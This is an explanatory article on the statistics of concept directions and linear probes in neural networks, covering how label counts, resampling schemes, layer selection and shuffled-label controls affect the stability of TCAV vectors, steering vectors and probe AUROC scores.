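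More negatives also don't help if they are the wrong ones. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that a concept direction can depend strongly on the often rather arbitrary choice of non-concept examples, and they build an adversarial attack that exploits this. In the politeness example, comparing polite messages with rude ones gives one δ, and comparing them with random web text gives another. Adding web text makes the estimate of the second δ more precise but brings it no closer to the first.

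### Random negatives and logistic regression

Logistic regression has no such simple formula for its error, but Wenkmann and Garreau proved, under four assumptions, that the variance due to random negatives falls at the same rate. They use an L2 penalty, keep the n concept examples fixed, draw N random examples as negatives, and let N grow without limit.

- **Surrounded mean.** The random examples lie on all sides of the average concept example. In every direction, at least some fixed share of them lies beyond that average by some fixed distance.
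- **Intercept.** As the negatives accumulate, the intercept falls in such a way that N times its exponential approaches a finite constant. In effect, the classifier's baseline probability for the concept shrinks like 1/N.
- **Consistency.** The weight vector approaches a fixed limit.
- **Light tails.** Very large activations are so rare that certain exponential averages stay finite. Any bounded activations satisfy this.

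Under these assumptions, the gap between the fitted weights and their limit, multiplied by √N, approaches a multivariate normal distribution with a fixed covariance as N grows. With one further technical condition, the total variance of the weights falls as 1/N, so using ten times as many random examples cuts the variance to a tenth and the typical length of the error to about a third. Wenkmann and Garreau prove a similar result for the hinge loss of support vector machines. For the difference of means, the variance is exactly the trace of the random examples' covariance divided by N, which is the negatives' term in the error formula.

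The consistency assumption already implies convergence, so the theorem adds only the rate. The limit also depends on the particular set of concept examples. Another 50 striped photographs would give a different limit, and no number of random photographs would close the gap between the two. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues treat the concept examples as random too, and find that with unlimited negatives the covariance of the difference of means approaches Σ₊/n₊ instead of zero. The two results are compatible because the first applies when only the negatives are redrawn, and the second when both classes are.

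### How the variance falls in real networks

Wenkmann and Garreau tested the rate on four kinds of data:

- **Images.** The concepts were "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted", mainly in the image classifier ResNet-50.
- **Tables.** They trained small networks to predict income from census records, with "male" and "female" as the concepts.
- **Text.** Lists of positive, negative and neutral adjectives defined the concepts in a BERT sentiment classifier and in the language model SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct.
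- **Images with text.** They used the vision layers of CLIP and LLaVA-1.5.

For each N between 10 and 300, they fitted 50 concept vectors, each on a fresh draw of N random examples from a pool of 1,000 to 50,000. They then summed the variances of the vectors' entries and repeated the procedure ten times.

They conclude that the variance falls roughly as 1/N for every method and kind of data, but their fitted curves, which have the form a/N + b, are less uniform. An exact 1/N law would cut the variance by a factor of 30 between N = 10 and N = 300. In one layer of ResNet-50, the fitted curve for the difference of means falls by a factor of 21 and the one for logistic regression by a factor of 7. The curve for hinge loss falls only from 0.79 to 0.50, so nearly all the variance that remains at N = 300 comes from the constant b, and more random examples would hardly reduce it. The constant may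 be large because the default hinge-loss classifier trains by stochastic gradient descent, which adds randomness of its own.

Changing the layer, normalisation, penalty strength or optimiser affected the size of the variance more than its downward trend. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore advise recalibrating the number of examples for each new model or layer. For a stable direction, they recommend the difference of means, which gave the lowest variance for a given amount of computation, with as many random examples as the available compute allows.

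In an appendix, Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of concept examples and kept the procedure for the random ones fixed. Directions became more stable with more concept examples in all four kinds of data, as the positives' term in the error formula implies. This experiment is the more relevant one when positives are scarce, but it may make the directions look steadier than they are. If the subsamples are drawn without replacement from a small pool, large ones share many examples, and their directions agree partly for that reason. Wenkmann and Garreau also caution that a larger set of concept examples can still represent the concept badly.

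### Why TCAV scores can stay variable

A steadier direction may not make the conclusion drawn from it steadier. In Kim and colleagues' zebra-and-stripes test, the result is the TCAV score, which is the share of zebra images with a positive sensitivity. An image's sensitivity is the rate at which the network's zebra score rises as the activation moves along the "striped" vector.

The variance of each sensitivity also falls as 1/N. But Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the TCAV score often fell at first, then levelled off. They attribute this to borderline points, images whose sensitivity is zero or close to it. Suppose 30 of 100 zebra images have clearly positive sensitivities, 30 have clearly negative ones and 40 are borderline. All the images share one concept vector, so a tiny change in its direction can flip the signs of many borderline sensitivities at once. If all 40 flip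 together, the score jumps between 0.3 and 0.7.

As examples are added, the sign of an image's estimated sensitivity eventually settles unless the true sensitivity is exactly zero. In the bell-curve model of *α-TCAV*, an image with true sensitivity m gets a positive estimate with probability Φ(√N·m/σ), where σ²/N is the variance of the estimate. If m is a tenth of σ, the probability is 62% at N = 10, 84% at N = 100 and 99.9% at N = 1,000. Since the tests stopped at 300 random examples, some of the plateaus may have been slow declines.

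The height of the plateau also varied greatly. In one layer of ResNet-50, the fitted curve for logistic regression levels off at a standard deviation of about 0.04, which rarely matters. For hinge loss on the income data, the plateaus are at 0.23 to 0.31, enough to turn a score of 0.7 into 0.5. But the direction had not settled in those hinge-loss fits either, so borderline points probably don't explain all of the variation.

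Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting the random examples into several sets, fitting a vector on each and averaging the TCAV scores. With 2,000 random examples in total, the variance of the average fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of sets. They therefore advise using one large fit to get a stable direction, but many smaller fits to get a stable TCAV score.

### Smoothing the vote in α-TCAV

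In *α-TCAV* (May 2026), Schnoor and colleagues argue against splitting the examples. Splitting reduces the scatter, but it also biases the average score toward 0.5, or "no effect", because each of s smaller fits has s times the variance of one fit on all the examples. For example, if an image's sensitivity would be positive in 98% of fits on the full set, it would be positive in only 84% of fits on a quarter of the set, and the average would settle around 0.84.

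One proposed method fits the probe once and gives each image a fractional vote. It divides the image's sensitivity by its standard error and applies the standard normal cumulative distribution function Φ, so a sensitivity of 0.6 standard errors counts as 0.73 of a vote instead of a full one. This fraction is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, if the noise is normal and all values were equally plausible beforehand. For a difference of means, the standard errors come from the covariance matrix Σ₊/n₊ + Σ₋/n₋. A flatter version of the vote gives the same expected score as s separate fits. Its variance is no larger than theirs, and is about a third smaller for a neutral image.

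For an exactly neutral image, the softer vote doesn't converge as N grows either. At any N, it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12, compared with 1/4 for the hard vote. Values near 0 or 1, which suggest a clear effect, are therefore less common than with the hard vote.

Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds, using ten attributes, ten species and sets of 40, 160 and 400 examples. They redrew the examples 250 times in each setting. The variance of the directions fell roughly as 1/N. The original TCAV score was the most variable at every set size, but its variance also fell with more examples, which fits the view that few images are exactly neutral.

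They compared the scores with two reference directions. The pooled direction was the difference between all the birds with an attribute and all those without it. The balanced direction took that difference within each species and then averaged across species, because an attribute that is common in some species and rare in others can make the pooled direction partly a species direction. The error of some smoothed scores, measured against the balanced direction, rose slightly with more labelled examples. The extra examples reduced the noise around the pooled direction, which made its systematic difference from the balanced one easier to see.

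## How many labels it takes before refitted directions agree

The noise formulas predict how closely two refits will agree at any number of labels, given a concept's noise ratio ρ. For real concepts, ρ has to be measured. Some of the best evidence comes from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun's master's thesis of June 2025, which tracks how the directions for 36 datasets stabilise as the number of labelled pairs grows.

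### Subsets against a 500-pair reference

Braun used Llama 2 7B Chat and datasets that each cover one behaviour or personality trait an assistant might show. One trait is myopia, the preference for a small reward now over a larger one later. A typical question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, with the answers marked A and B. For each question, Braun appended the answer that shows the behaviour, then separately the one that doesn't, and recorded the layer 13 activation on the answer token each time. Subtracting one activation from the other gives one difference per question, and the average difference is the concept direction.

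For each dataset, Braun averaged 500 such differences to get a reference direction. He then drew random subsets of 15 pairs, 30 pairs and so on up to 150, with 25 draws at each size, and measured the cosine between each subset's direction and the reference. In most datasets, the cosine passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for a stable direction in most datasets, and used 250 by default.

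These figures make the directions look more stable than they are, because the 150 pairs are among the 500. Any chance pattern in the subset is also present, in diluted form, in the full set, which raises the cosine between the two directions. Even if the labels were pure noise, the direction fitted to m of N pairs would have a cosine of about √(m/N) with the direction fitted to all N, which is 0.55 for 150 out of 500.

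For a real concept, the noise formula gives a cosine between subset and reference of about

√((1 + ρ/N) / (1 + ρ/m)).

A dataset at exactly 0.95 with m = 150 and N = 500 therefore has a ρ of about 24. Its 150-pair direction would have a cosine of about 0.93 with the true direction, and two independent sets of 150 pairs would agree at only about 0.86. A dataset at exactly 0.9 with 100 pairs would have a ρ of about 31, and two independent sets of that size would agree at about 0.76. Nobody has measured these values, but the calculations suggest that in the borderline case, 150 pairs give a direction about 20 degrees from the true one. Most of the datasets did better than the borderline.

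The lengths of the differences give a second estimate of ρ. The more the individual differences vary in direction, the more they cancel and the shorter their average is relative to them. In Braun's data, individual differences were about twice as long as their average for the easiest behaviours to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest. That implies a ρ of about 3 for the easiest and at least 15 for the hardest, which fits the estimate from the cosines.

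All of these values are far below the 512 in the earlier example with equal noise in every dimension. Concentrated variance and the pairing of two answers to the same question probably explain much of the gap. Pairing may not cancel the effect of the answer letter, though. If the answer showing the behaviour is A in some questions and B in others, each difference also includes the difference between the letters, whose sign varies between pairs. Using equal numbers of both kinds of question can remove this noise from the average.

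Braun also tried prompts that begin with an instruction to show the behaviour or to avoid it. These prompts omit the answer, and the activation comes from the last token of the prompt. Ten pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 with the reference in most datasets. Ten pairs are such a small part of the reference that the overlap hardly matters, and the implied ρ is at most about 1.1.

For each of these noise ratios, the table shows how many pairs each fit needs for two independent fits to reach a given cosine. The last row is the earlier example and counts labels per class instead of pairs.

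| Case | ρ | Cosine 0.5 | Cosine 0.8 | Cosine 0.9 | Cosine 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction prompts, borderline dataset | 1.1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 21 |
| Appended answers, easiest behaviours to steer | 3 | 3 | 12 | 27 | 57 |
| Appended answers, hardest behaviours to steer | 15 or more | 15 | 60 | 135 | 285 |
| Appended answers, borderline dataset | 24 | 24 | 96 | 216 | 456 |
| Equal noise in 4,096 dimensions | 512 | 512 | 2,048 | 4,608 | 9,728 |

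Ten pairs would thus give refits that agree at 0.9 in the first case and at 0.29 in the fourth, with the same model and the same behaviours. However, part of the direction that settles so quickly with the instruction prompts may reflect the wording of the instructions. If the same encouraging and discouraging sentences recur across pairs, the difference between those sentences is in every pair too, and averaging can't remove it.

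### Refits that share most of their labels

*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the stability of several fitting methods, including its own version of logistic regression with an L2 penalty. A linear boundary could separate the training labels perfectly in 152 of the 168 combinations of dataset and layer it checked, so the choice of penalty strength, λ, matters a great deal.

RAPTOR chooses the penalty λ separately for every model, layer and concept. It rescales each coordinate of the activations to the same spread, fits the probe with 100 different penalties, and keeps the penalty with the highest accuracy on a validation set. If several tie for the highest accuracy, it keeps the strongest. It then refits on the training and validation examples together, converts the weights back to the original coordinates and scales them to unit length. This tie-breaking rule probably matters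 most when labels are few. With 100 labelled examples, the standard split would leave 16 for validation, so accuracy could take only 17 values. Many penalties will tie, and the rule will tend to pick a strong one.

For the stability test, Gao and colleagues took three language models and six datasets, on subjects such as sarcasm, hate speech and the truth of statements about cities. They dropped a random 20% of the labels, refitted everything, including the choice of λ, and repeated this 20 times. Stability was the average cosine between the 20 directions, ignoring sign. They averaged it over all layers of a model, and the medians over the 18 combinations of model and dataset were:

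| Method | Median stability |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.99 |
| GCS, which models a concept as a distribution over directions | 0.95 |
| RAPTOR | 0.90 |
| Logistic regression with a preset penalty | 0.81 |
| xRFM, a nonlinear method | 0.70 |

Tuning the penalty made logistic regression more stable in 15 of the 18 combinations. The difference of means was the most stable of the five methods but also the least accurate. Its accuracy at each model's best layer was about 4 percentage points below RAPTOR's, averaged over six models. Some of that gap may come from its cut-off, the midpoint between the class averages, rather than from its direction.

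The stability scores are hard to take at face value, because two runs that each keep 80% of the labels have on average 80% of their data in common. For a difference of means, labels that were pure noise would still score about 0.8. If two fits share a fraction f of their labels and have a cosine of c, the noise formula implies that independent fits of the same size would agree at about

(c − f)/(1 − f).

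The 0.99 for the difference of means then becomes about 0.95, which is still very good, but a score of 0.90 would become 0.5. This correction doesn't strictly apply to RAPTOR, because logistic regression isn't an average of the examples. Logistic regression with the preset penalty scored as low as 0.68 on one model, which would be impossible for a difference of means, so its direction evidently reacts more strongly to a change of labels than an average would. Still, the correction shows that a score of 0.90 guarantees little when the fits share most of their data.

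The best layers look even more stable, with a median of 1.00 for every method except xRFM. The change of coordinates may partly explain this. Converting the logistic weights back means dividing each one by the spread of its coordinate, so a coordinate that hardly varies can get a very large weight. Every refit would then point almost entirely along that coordinate, whatever the concept. The xRFM directions stayed in the rescaled coordinates, where this can't happen, and their stability never rounded to 1.00. This difference in coordinates also makes the comparison with xRFM somewhat unfair.

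Other resampling methods have the same problem to different degrees. The next table shows the agreement each would give for difference-of-means directions, first for labels that are pure noise, then for a concept where independent fits of the same size agree at 0.5. Each bootstrap refit draws as many examples as the full set contains, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all.

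| Comparison | Pure noise | True agreement of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two disjoint halves | 0 | 0.50 |
| Two bootstrap samples | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| A subset of 150 and the full 500 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Two runs that each drop 20% | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Only the disjoint halves give the agreement directly.

### Stable results from directions that may have moved

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, did use disjoint halves, but to study when a language model acquires a concept during training. They defined Concept Energy, which measures how much of the gradient of the model's training loss lies within a probe's directions. They compare that share with the share for a random set of directions, on a logarithmic scale, and subtract the same quantity for a control probe fitted on random labels.

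In one check on the small model Pythia-410M, they split the sentences into two halves and refitted probes for parts of speech on each. They used one half to measure when Concept Energy first peaked, and the other to measure when probe performance rose most steeply. The two times differed by no more than half the interval between saved versions of the model, whichever half they used for which measurement. So the match was not an artefact of using the same probes for both measurements.

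Wang and colleagues also fitted the probes on a quarter, a sixteenth and a sixty-fourth of the data. Peak Concept Energy stayed between 0.98 and 1.14 times its full-data value, but without the control probe it rose to between 1.7 and 3.1 times its full-data value.

Neither check compared the directions. A quantity computed from a direction can stay about the same while the direction changes a lot, just as two barely related directions can both have a high AUROC. It can also change with the number of labels even when the model hasn't changed, as the uncorrected measure did. Someone who plans to publish such a quantity should therefore refit the probe and recompute both the quantity and the cosine. An easy way to find out how much of the result comes from the size of the label set is to fit a control probe on the same number of randomly assigned labels.

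### Estimating the noise ratio from one's own labels

Anyone with a set of labelled examples can measure how well their own directions agree. For a difference of means, the procedure is short:

1. Divide the examples at random into two halves, with m labels per class (or m pairs) in each.
2. Fit a direction on each half and compute the cosine between them.
3. Repeat with about 20 new divisions and average the cosines to get c.
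4. Estimate the noise ratio as ρ = m(1/c − 1).
5. Use ρ to calculate the agreement at other label counts.

Suppose the politeness researcher now has 200 polite and 200 rude messages. Each half has m = 100, and the average cosine between directions fitted on the two halves is 0.6, so ρ is about 67. A direction fitted on all 200 per class should have a cosine of about 0.75 with a refit on 200 new ones per class, and about 0.87 with the true direction. To reach 0.9 with the true direction, she needs about 284 labels per class, which is 84 more than she has. To reach 0.95, she needs about 617.

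The cosine between halves also avoids the earlier bias, in which the length of a single estimated difference made small samples look too good. Each half's difference includes its own error, but the two errors are unrelated, so on average they add nothing to the dot product.

The examples in one half must be independent of those in the other. If a paraphrase of a rude sentence lands in the other half, the halves share some noise and their directions will agree too well. Such links mattered when Gao and colleagues compared accuracy on a dataset of factual statements. RAPTOR's lead over xRFM at the best layer was 1.94 percentage points when statements about the same subject could be in both the training and the test set, and 0.01 points when they couldn't. A test of agreement should likewise keep all the messages from one conversation or template in the same half.

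Both fits also have to come from the same layer, because the directions for one concept at different layers are often misaligned (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026, *CircuitSteer*). If the researcher chooses the best layer separately for each half of the data, a low cosine may only mean that the two layers were different.

Averaging over many divisions removes the chance effect of any particular division, but the estimate of ρ is still uncertain because every division reuses the same 400 messages. If the noise is spread over about 100 dimensions, a true cosine of 0.6 could easily be measured as 0.55 or 0.65, which would give a ρ of 82 or 54. The target of 284 labels therefore becomes a range from about 230 to 350.

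With few labels, the cosine may be indistinguishable from the chance level, which is about 1/√d, or 0.016 for d = 4,096 equally noisy dimensions and 0.1 for 100. Ten labels per class give halves of five. If ρ is 24, the expected cosine is then 0.17, not much above 0.1. If ρ is 512, it is 0.01, below even the lower chance level. The procedure can then return any large number for ρ, or a negative one, and the researcher learns only that ten labels per class are too few. If ρ is 3, the expected cosine is 0.63, so even ten labels per class would show that the direction is fairly stable.

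A researcher can find the chance level for a particular model by shuffling the labels within each half, refitting and recording the cosine, and repeating this a few hundred times. The spread of these cosines around zero is the chance level. Shuffling overstates the chance level when the concept is strong, because the difference between the classes then counts as noise, but the real cosine should still be far above it.

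Part of the procedure carries over to logistic regression. Gao and colleagues analysed an idealised model in which activations follow a bell curve and a true direction generates the labels. In that model, too, the cosine between two independent fits is approximately the square of each fit's cosine with the true direction. So if two halves agree at 0.64, each has a cosine of about 0.8 with the true direction. Extrapolating to other label counts is riskier, because the effect of the penalty changes with the number of labels. It is safer to compare fits on disjoint sets of 25, 50 and 100 labels per class and look at the trend. The same check is useful for the difference of means, where the estimate of ρ should be about the same at every size. If it climbs steadily, some of the examples are probably not independent.

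### Disagreement between data sources

Probes fitted to two halves of one dataset can give exactly the same direction even when a probe fitted to another dataset for the same concept would give a different one. Adding more labels of the same kind doesn't remove that difference.

Braun compared seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they contained an instruction, whether they contained five worked examples of the behaviour, and whether the answer was appended. For each behaviour he fitted one direction per type, on 250 pairs. The cosines between directions from different types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. The highest, 0.61 and above, were between types that had the answer appended and also contained an instruction, worked examples or both.

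Sampling noise explains very little of this disagreement. Even at a ρ of 24, two independent fits on 250 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.91. The contrast between stable directions within a type and low agreement across types is sharpest for two of the types without an appended answer, one with an instruction alone and one with an instruction and worked examples. Ten pairs were nearly enough to determine each of these two directions in most datasets, yet the cosines among the types without an appended answer were only 0.32 to 0.44.

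Braun suggests that directions from prompts with and without an appended answer differ because the model has to predict the answer letter in one case and the text after the answer in the other. This can't explain the low cosines among the prompt types without an appended answer, since their activations all come from the same position. Those differences must come from the text before the question. A low cosine between two directions doesn't mean that one of them is wrong, and on average the directions from all seven prompt types steered the model about equally well.

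The split-half procedure can separate the two causes of disagreement. If c₁ is the agreement between refits within one source and c₂ is the agreement within another, noise multiplies the cosine between the sources by √(c₁c₂). Dividing the measured cosine by this factor estimates the cosine with unlimited labels. At c₁ = c₂ = 0.91, a measured cosine of 0.44 becomes 0.48. The politeness researcher can make this correction if she has both emails and forum posts. A corrected cosine near 1 means that the sources share a direction and she can safely pool them to reduce the noise.

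If the corrected cosine is low, adding sources helps more than adding labels from the same source. Suppose the difference between the classes in each source is a shared vector plus an offset specific to that source, and the offsets are unrelated and about equally long. If the cosine between sources is 0.4, the squared length of an offset is 1.5 times that of the shared vector. Even with unlimited labels, a direction fitted to one source would then have a cosine of only 0.63 with the shared direction.

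Suppose ρ is 24 within each source and she can label 100 examples per class. Taking them all from one source gives a cosine of about 0.57 with the shared direction. Taking ten per class from each of ten sources gives about 0.76, because the offsets partly cancel. The gain would be smaller if the offsets were related, as they may be when the same language model wrote all the examples. The calculation also assumes that she wants the shared direction. If she will only score emails, the offset for emails is part of what she needs to detect, so she should label emails.

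## What held-out AUROC shows and what it misses

Researchers usually report a probe's held-out AUROC, and few refit the probe on fresh labels to see whether its direction changes. Held-out AUROC can be high even when the direction is far from the true one, and with few test examples it can also be high by chance.

### From a cosine to an AUROC

Suppose that both classes follow bell curves with equal noise in every dimension, and that their averages lie d′ standard deviations apart. Along a fitted direction whose cosine with the true direction is c, the distance between the averages shrinks by a factor of c while the noise stays the same. The separation of the scores is therefore d′c, and the earlier formula for bell-curve scores becomes

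AUROC = Φ(d′c/√2).

| Cosine with the true direction | Angle | AUROC at d′ = 2 | AUROC at d′ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84° | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 73° | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | 46° | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.90 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0° | 0.92 | 0.998 |

At a separation of 4, AUROC reaches 0.92 while the probe's direction is still 60 degrees off (a cosine of 0.5). Reducing the error to 26 degrees (a cosine of 0.9) takes nearly 13 times as many labels and raises AUROC by only about 0.07. Removing the remaining 26 degrees would add 0.003, less than the chance error of a test with 100 examples of each class.

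You also can't infer the cosine from an AUROC alone. The value 0.92 appears twice in the table, once for a weak concept with an exact direction and once for a strong concept with a poorly estimated one. More labels would raise the AUROC only for the strong concept.

### When the noise is uneven

Noise in real activations is uneven, so the cosine between the fitted direction and δ no longer determines the AUROC. The separation along a unit vector w is w·δ divided by √(wᵀΣw), the standard deviation of the scores. For example, if the separation along δ is 4, the noise level along δ is 1, and the fitted direction has a cosine of 0.9 with δ, the AUROC is 0.995 when the noise is even. It falls to 0.72 if the remaining component of the fitted direction lies along a dimension with a noise level of 10. If that component lies where activations hardly vary, the AUROC is 0.998 even at a cosine of 0.5,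 the same as along δ itself.

A difference of means has the most sampling error in the noisiest dimensions, so at a given cosine its AUROC will often be lower than the formula predicts, unless δ itself lies along one of those dimensions. A discriminant direction can rank examples better because it deviates from δ, as in the earlier example with message length.

The assumption of bell curves can also fail. Suppose a fifth of all rude messages are sarcastic, and the probe gives them the same distribution of scores as polite messages but scores every other rude message above all the polite ones. The AUROC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. A fairly good probe with random errors could have the same AUROC, so the number alone doesn't show that this probe can't detect sarcastic rudeness.

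### The standard error of an AUROC

With 10 positive and 10 negative test examples, an AUROC is an average over 100 pairs. If the pairs were independent, an AUROC of 0.9 would have a standard error of 0.03. But each example occurs in ten pairs, so one odd message affects ten comparisons at once. Hanley and McNeil's formula takes this into account. For an AUROC of A, the squared standard error is

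[A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊n₋),

where n₊ and n₋ are now the numbers of test examples. Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both outscore the same negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one positive outscores two random negatives. The formula approximates them as

Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

For A = 0.9, these are 0.818 and 0.853. With 10 examples of each class, the numerator is 0.09 + 9 × 0.008 + 9 × 0.043, or about 0.55. Dividing by 100 and taking the square root gives 0.074.

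| AUROC | 10 of each class | 30 of each | 100 of each | 500 of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.132 | 0.075 | 0.041 | 0.018 |
| 0.7 | 0.119 | 0.068 | 0.037 | 0.016 |
| 0.8 | 0.102 | 0.058 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| 0.9 | 0.074 | 0.042 | 0.023 | 0.010 |

For an AUROC of 0.9 measured on 10 held-out examples per class, an interval of plus or minus two standard errors would extend above 1. Computing the interval on the log-odds scale avoids this and gives a 95% interval of about 0.64 to 0.98. With 100 examples per class, the interval is 0.85 to 0.94.

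Adding only negatives doesn't make the estimate precise enough. With 10 positives, going from 10 to 1,000 negatives lowers the standard error from 0.074 to 0.065 by this formula. If the scores in both classes followed bell curves of equal width, the standard error with 1,000 negatives would be nearer 0.05, which is still too large to distinguish an AUROC of 0.9 from 0.85.

A researcher can use the formula before labelling any examples. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a clinical study of acute respiratory distress syndrome, did this to check whether its sample was large enough. For an expected AUROC of 0.75 and groups of 41 and 152 patients, the standard error was 0.047.

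*Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared the approximation with DeLong's method, which uses the full ranking, on forty sets of predictions about which molecules bind to a protein. The two methods agreed closely. The largest disagreements came from sets with only 8 and 16 positives, where the estimate of the error is itself unreliable.

This formula assumes independent examples, as does the formula for the error of a direction. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* warns that it may understate the uncertainty when several lesions come from one patient. It may do the same when several messages come from one conversation.

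### The cost of choosing the best layer

A model with 32 layers offers 32 possible probes, and researchers often report the best one. Suppose that no layer contains any information about the concept, and that the test set has 10 positives and 10 negatives. Each AUROC then scatters around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.132. The highest of 32 independent values from a bell curve lies on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer would score about

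0.5 + 2.07 × 0.132 = 0.77.

With 100 examples of each class, it would still score about 0.58. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the inflation from layers alone is smaller in practice. But researchers also try several penalties, fitting methods and ways of combining tokens, and each extra option makes a high score by chance more likely.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines a statistic that is especially prone to this. The statistic is meant to measure whether a model represents that it is being tested, and it equals the largest distance of AUROC from 0.5, above or below, across all layers. With no signal and 10 test examples of each class, the best of 32 independent layers would have an AUROC of about 0.81, after flipping the sign of any below 0.5. The actual test set had 400 items, so luck would have added much less. But the score also depended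 on choices that published descriptions leave open, such as which layers to include in the maximum and which tokens to drop before averaging. Across 12 versions of the procedure, these choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the score, an order of magnitude more than the differences between models.

### Nested cross-validation

The simplest remedy is to fix the layer and penalty in advance, perhaps from experience with other concepts. Otherwise the researcher needs separate examples for choosing and for testing. With only ten polite and ten rude messages, she can't spare a separate set for each purpose, but nested cross-validation lets her reuse them:

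1. Divide the messages into five folds, each with two polite and two rude ones.
2. Set one fold aside. On the other sixteen messages, run an ordinary cross-validation for every layer and penalty, and pick the best combination.
3. Refit the probe on all sixteen with that combination, and score the four messages in the fold set aside.
4. Repeat this for every fold. Compute the AUROC within each fold and average the five values.

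Polite and rude messages should be compared only within a fold, because each fold has its own probe, whose scores may be on a different scale. The average AUROC across the five folds estimates how well the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, works with sixteen labels. It doesn't describe any particular direction, since the chosen layer may differ from fold to fold.

The spread of the five values is not a confidence interval, because any two of the probes share most of their training messages and repeating the procedure with new folds reuses the same twenty messages. The review *Machine Learning for Clinical Outcome Prediction After Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement* therefore does not count variation across folds or repeated runs as sampling uncertainty.

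### Leakage between training and test examples

Related messages belong in the same fold, just as they belong together in the split-half test of agreement. Otherwise the probe can classify a paraphrase by its topic and wording, which raises the AUROC without making the probe any better at detecting rudeness.

Splitting matched pairs between the training and test sets lowers the AUROC instead. Suppose the polite version of a template is in the training set and the rude version is in the test set. Training on the polite version pulls the probe's direction slightly toward the template's own content, so the rude version scores too high. With few pairs and strong templates, this can push the AUROC of a useless probe below 0.5.

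Scaling each coordinate using the mean and spread of all the messages also leaks information about the test messages into the fit. The effect is usually small, and computing the mean and spread from the training messages alone avoids it.

### Shuffled-label controls

A researcher can check the whole procedure by running it on meaningless labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) made such checks a standard part of probing. For problems such as identifying parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang created a control task by giving each distinct word a random label that it kept wherever it occurred. A probe could learn these labels only by memorising words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Probes on two layers of ELMo, an early language model, had nearly the same accuracy on parts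 of speech but very different selectivity.

The control score depends on the model as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one. It is therefore safest to compare control scores within one model and layer.

The simplest check for leakage in a probe fitted on few labels is to shuffle the training labels, repeat every step, including the choice of layer, and score the result on the true test labels. Without leakage, the AUROC should average 0.5 over many shuffles, but a single shuffle is weak evidence. In the open model Olmo 3 7B, twenty refits of a harmfulness direction on shuffled labels had a mean AUROC of 0.51, but individual refits at late training checkpoints could score high or low by chance. This is probably because the two classes lie far apart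 in a trained model. If one shuffled group happens to contain slightly more harmful prompts than the other, the difference between their averages can still point along the harmfulness direction.

The researcher should shuffle the labels a few hundred times and compare the real AUROC with the AUROCs from the shuffled labels. If 4 of 199 shuffles give an AUROC at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 0.025.

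The shuffle can also be designed to preserve a nuisance variable's relationship to the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to separate states that lead to a correct answer from those that fail. Success rates differed by a state's position in the model's reasoning, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. One control shuffled labels only among states at the same position within each fold, which kept every position's success rate unchanged. Probes trained on the real labels still beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

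An ordinary shuffle of the labels would have missed that problem, because it breaks their link to position along with every other link. A politeness probe that has learned only length also easily beats its shuffled controls. Shuffled controls can expose leakage and lucky choices, but they can't show that a probe has learned a correlated feature instead of the concept.

### A perfect training score with little behind it

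*Intention Collapse* (Vera, 2026) reports training and test AUROC side by side. Its probes used a language model's activations just before it wrote the first token to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. Each of the 18 combinations of model, question set and prompt had 200 questions, with 120 for training, 40 for choosing settings and 40 for testing. The probes were logistic regressions with an L2 penalty, trained on joined activations from several layers, which gave them tens of thousands of input features.

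For Mistral-7B answering school maths problems directly, the training AUROC was 1.00 and the test AUROC was 0.57, with a 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.79. A probe fitted on shuffled labels scored 0.53. For the same model on multiple-choice science questions, the training AUROC was also 1.00, but the test AUROC was 0.86, with an interval of 0.75 to 0.95. Across all 18 combinations, training AUROC never fell below 0.95, while test AUROC ranged from 0.46 to 0.86.

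The interval for the maths problems is probably too narrow. Mistral answered only 11% of them correctly, so the 40 test questions would include four or five correct answers. With 4 positives and 36 negatives, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.16, and the interval calculated on the log-odds scale is roughly 0.27 to 0.82. The total of 200 questions is misleading because the rarer class limits the precision.

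The shuffled-label scores averaged 0.53 over the 18 combinations, and 15 were above 0.5. This may be chance, since several combinations share the same questions. Or the procedure may raise every score slightly, so test values of 0.55 or 0.60 deserve little weight.

### How a correlated feature produces a high AUROC

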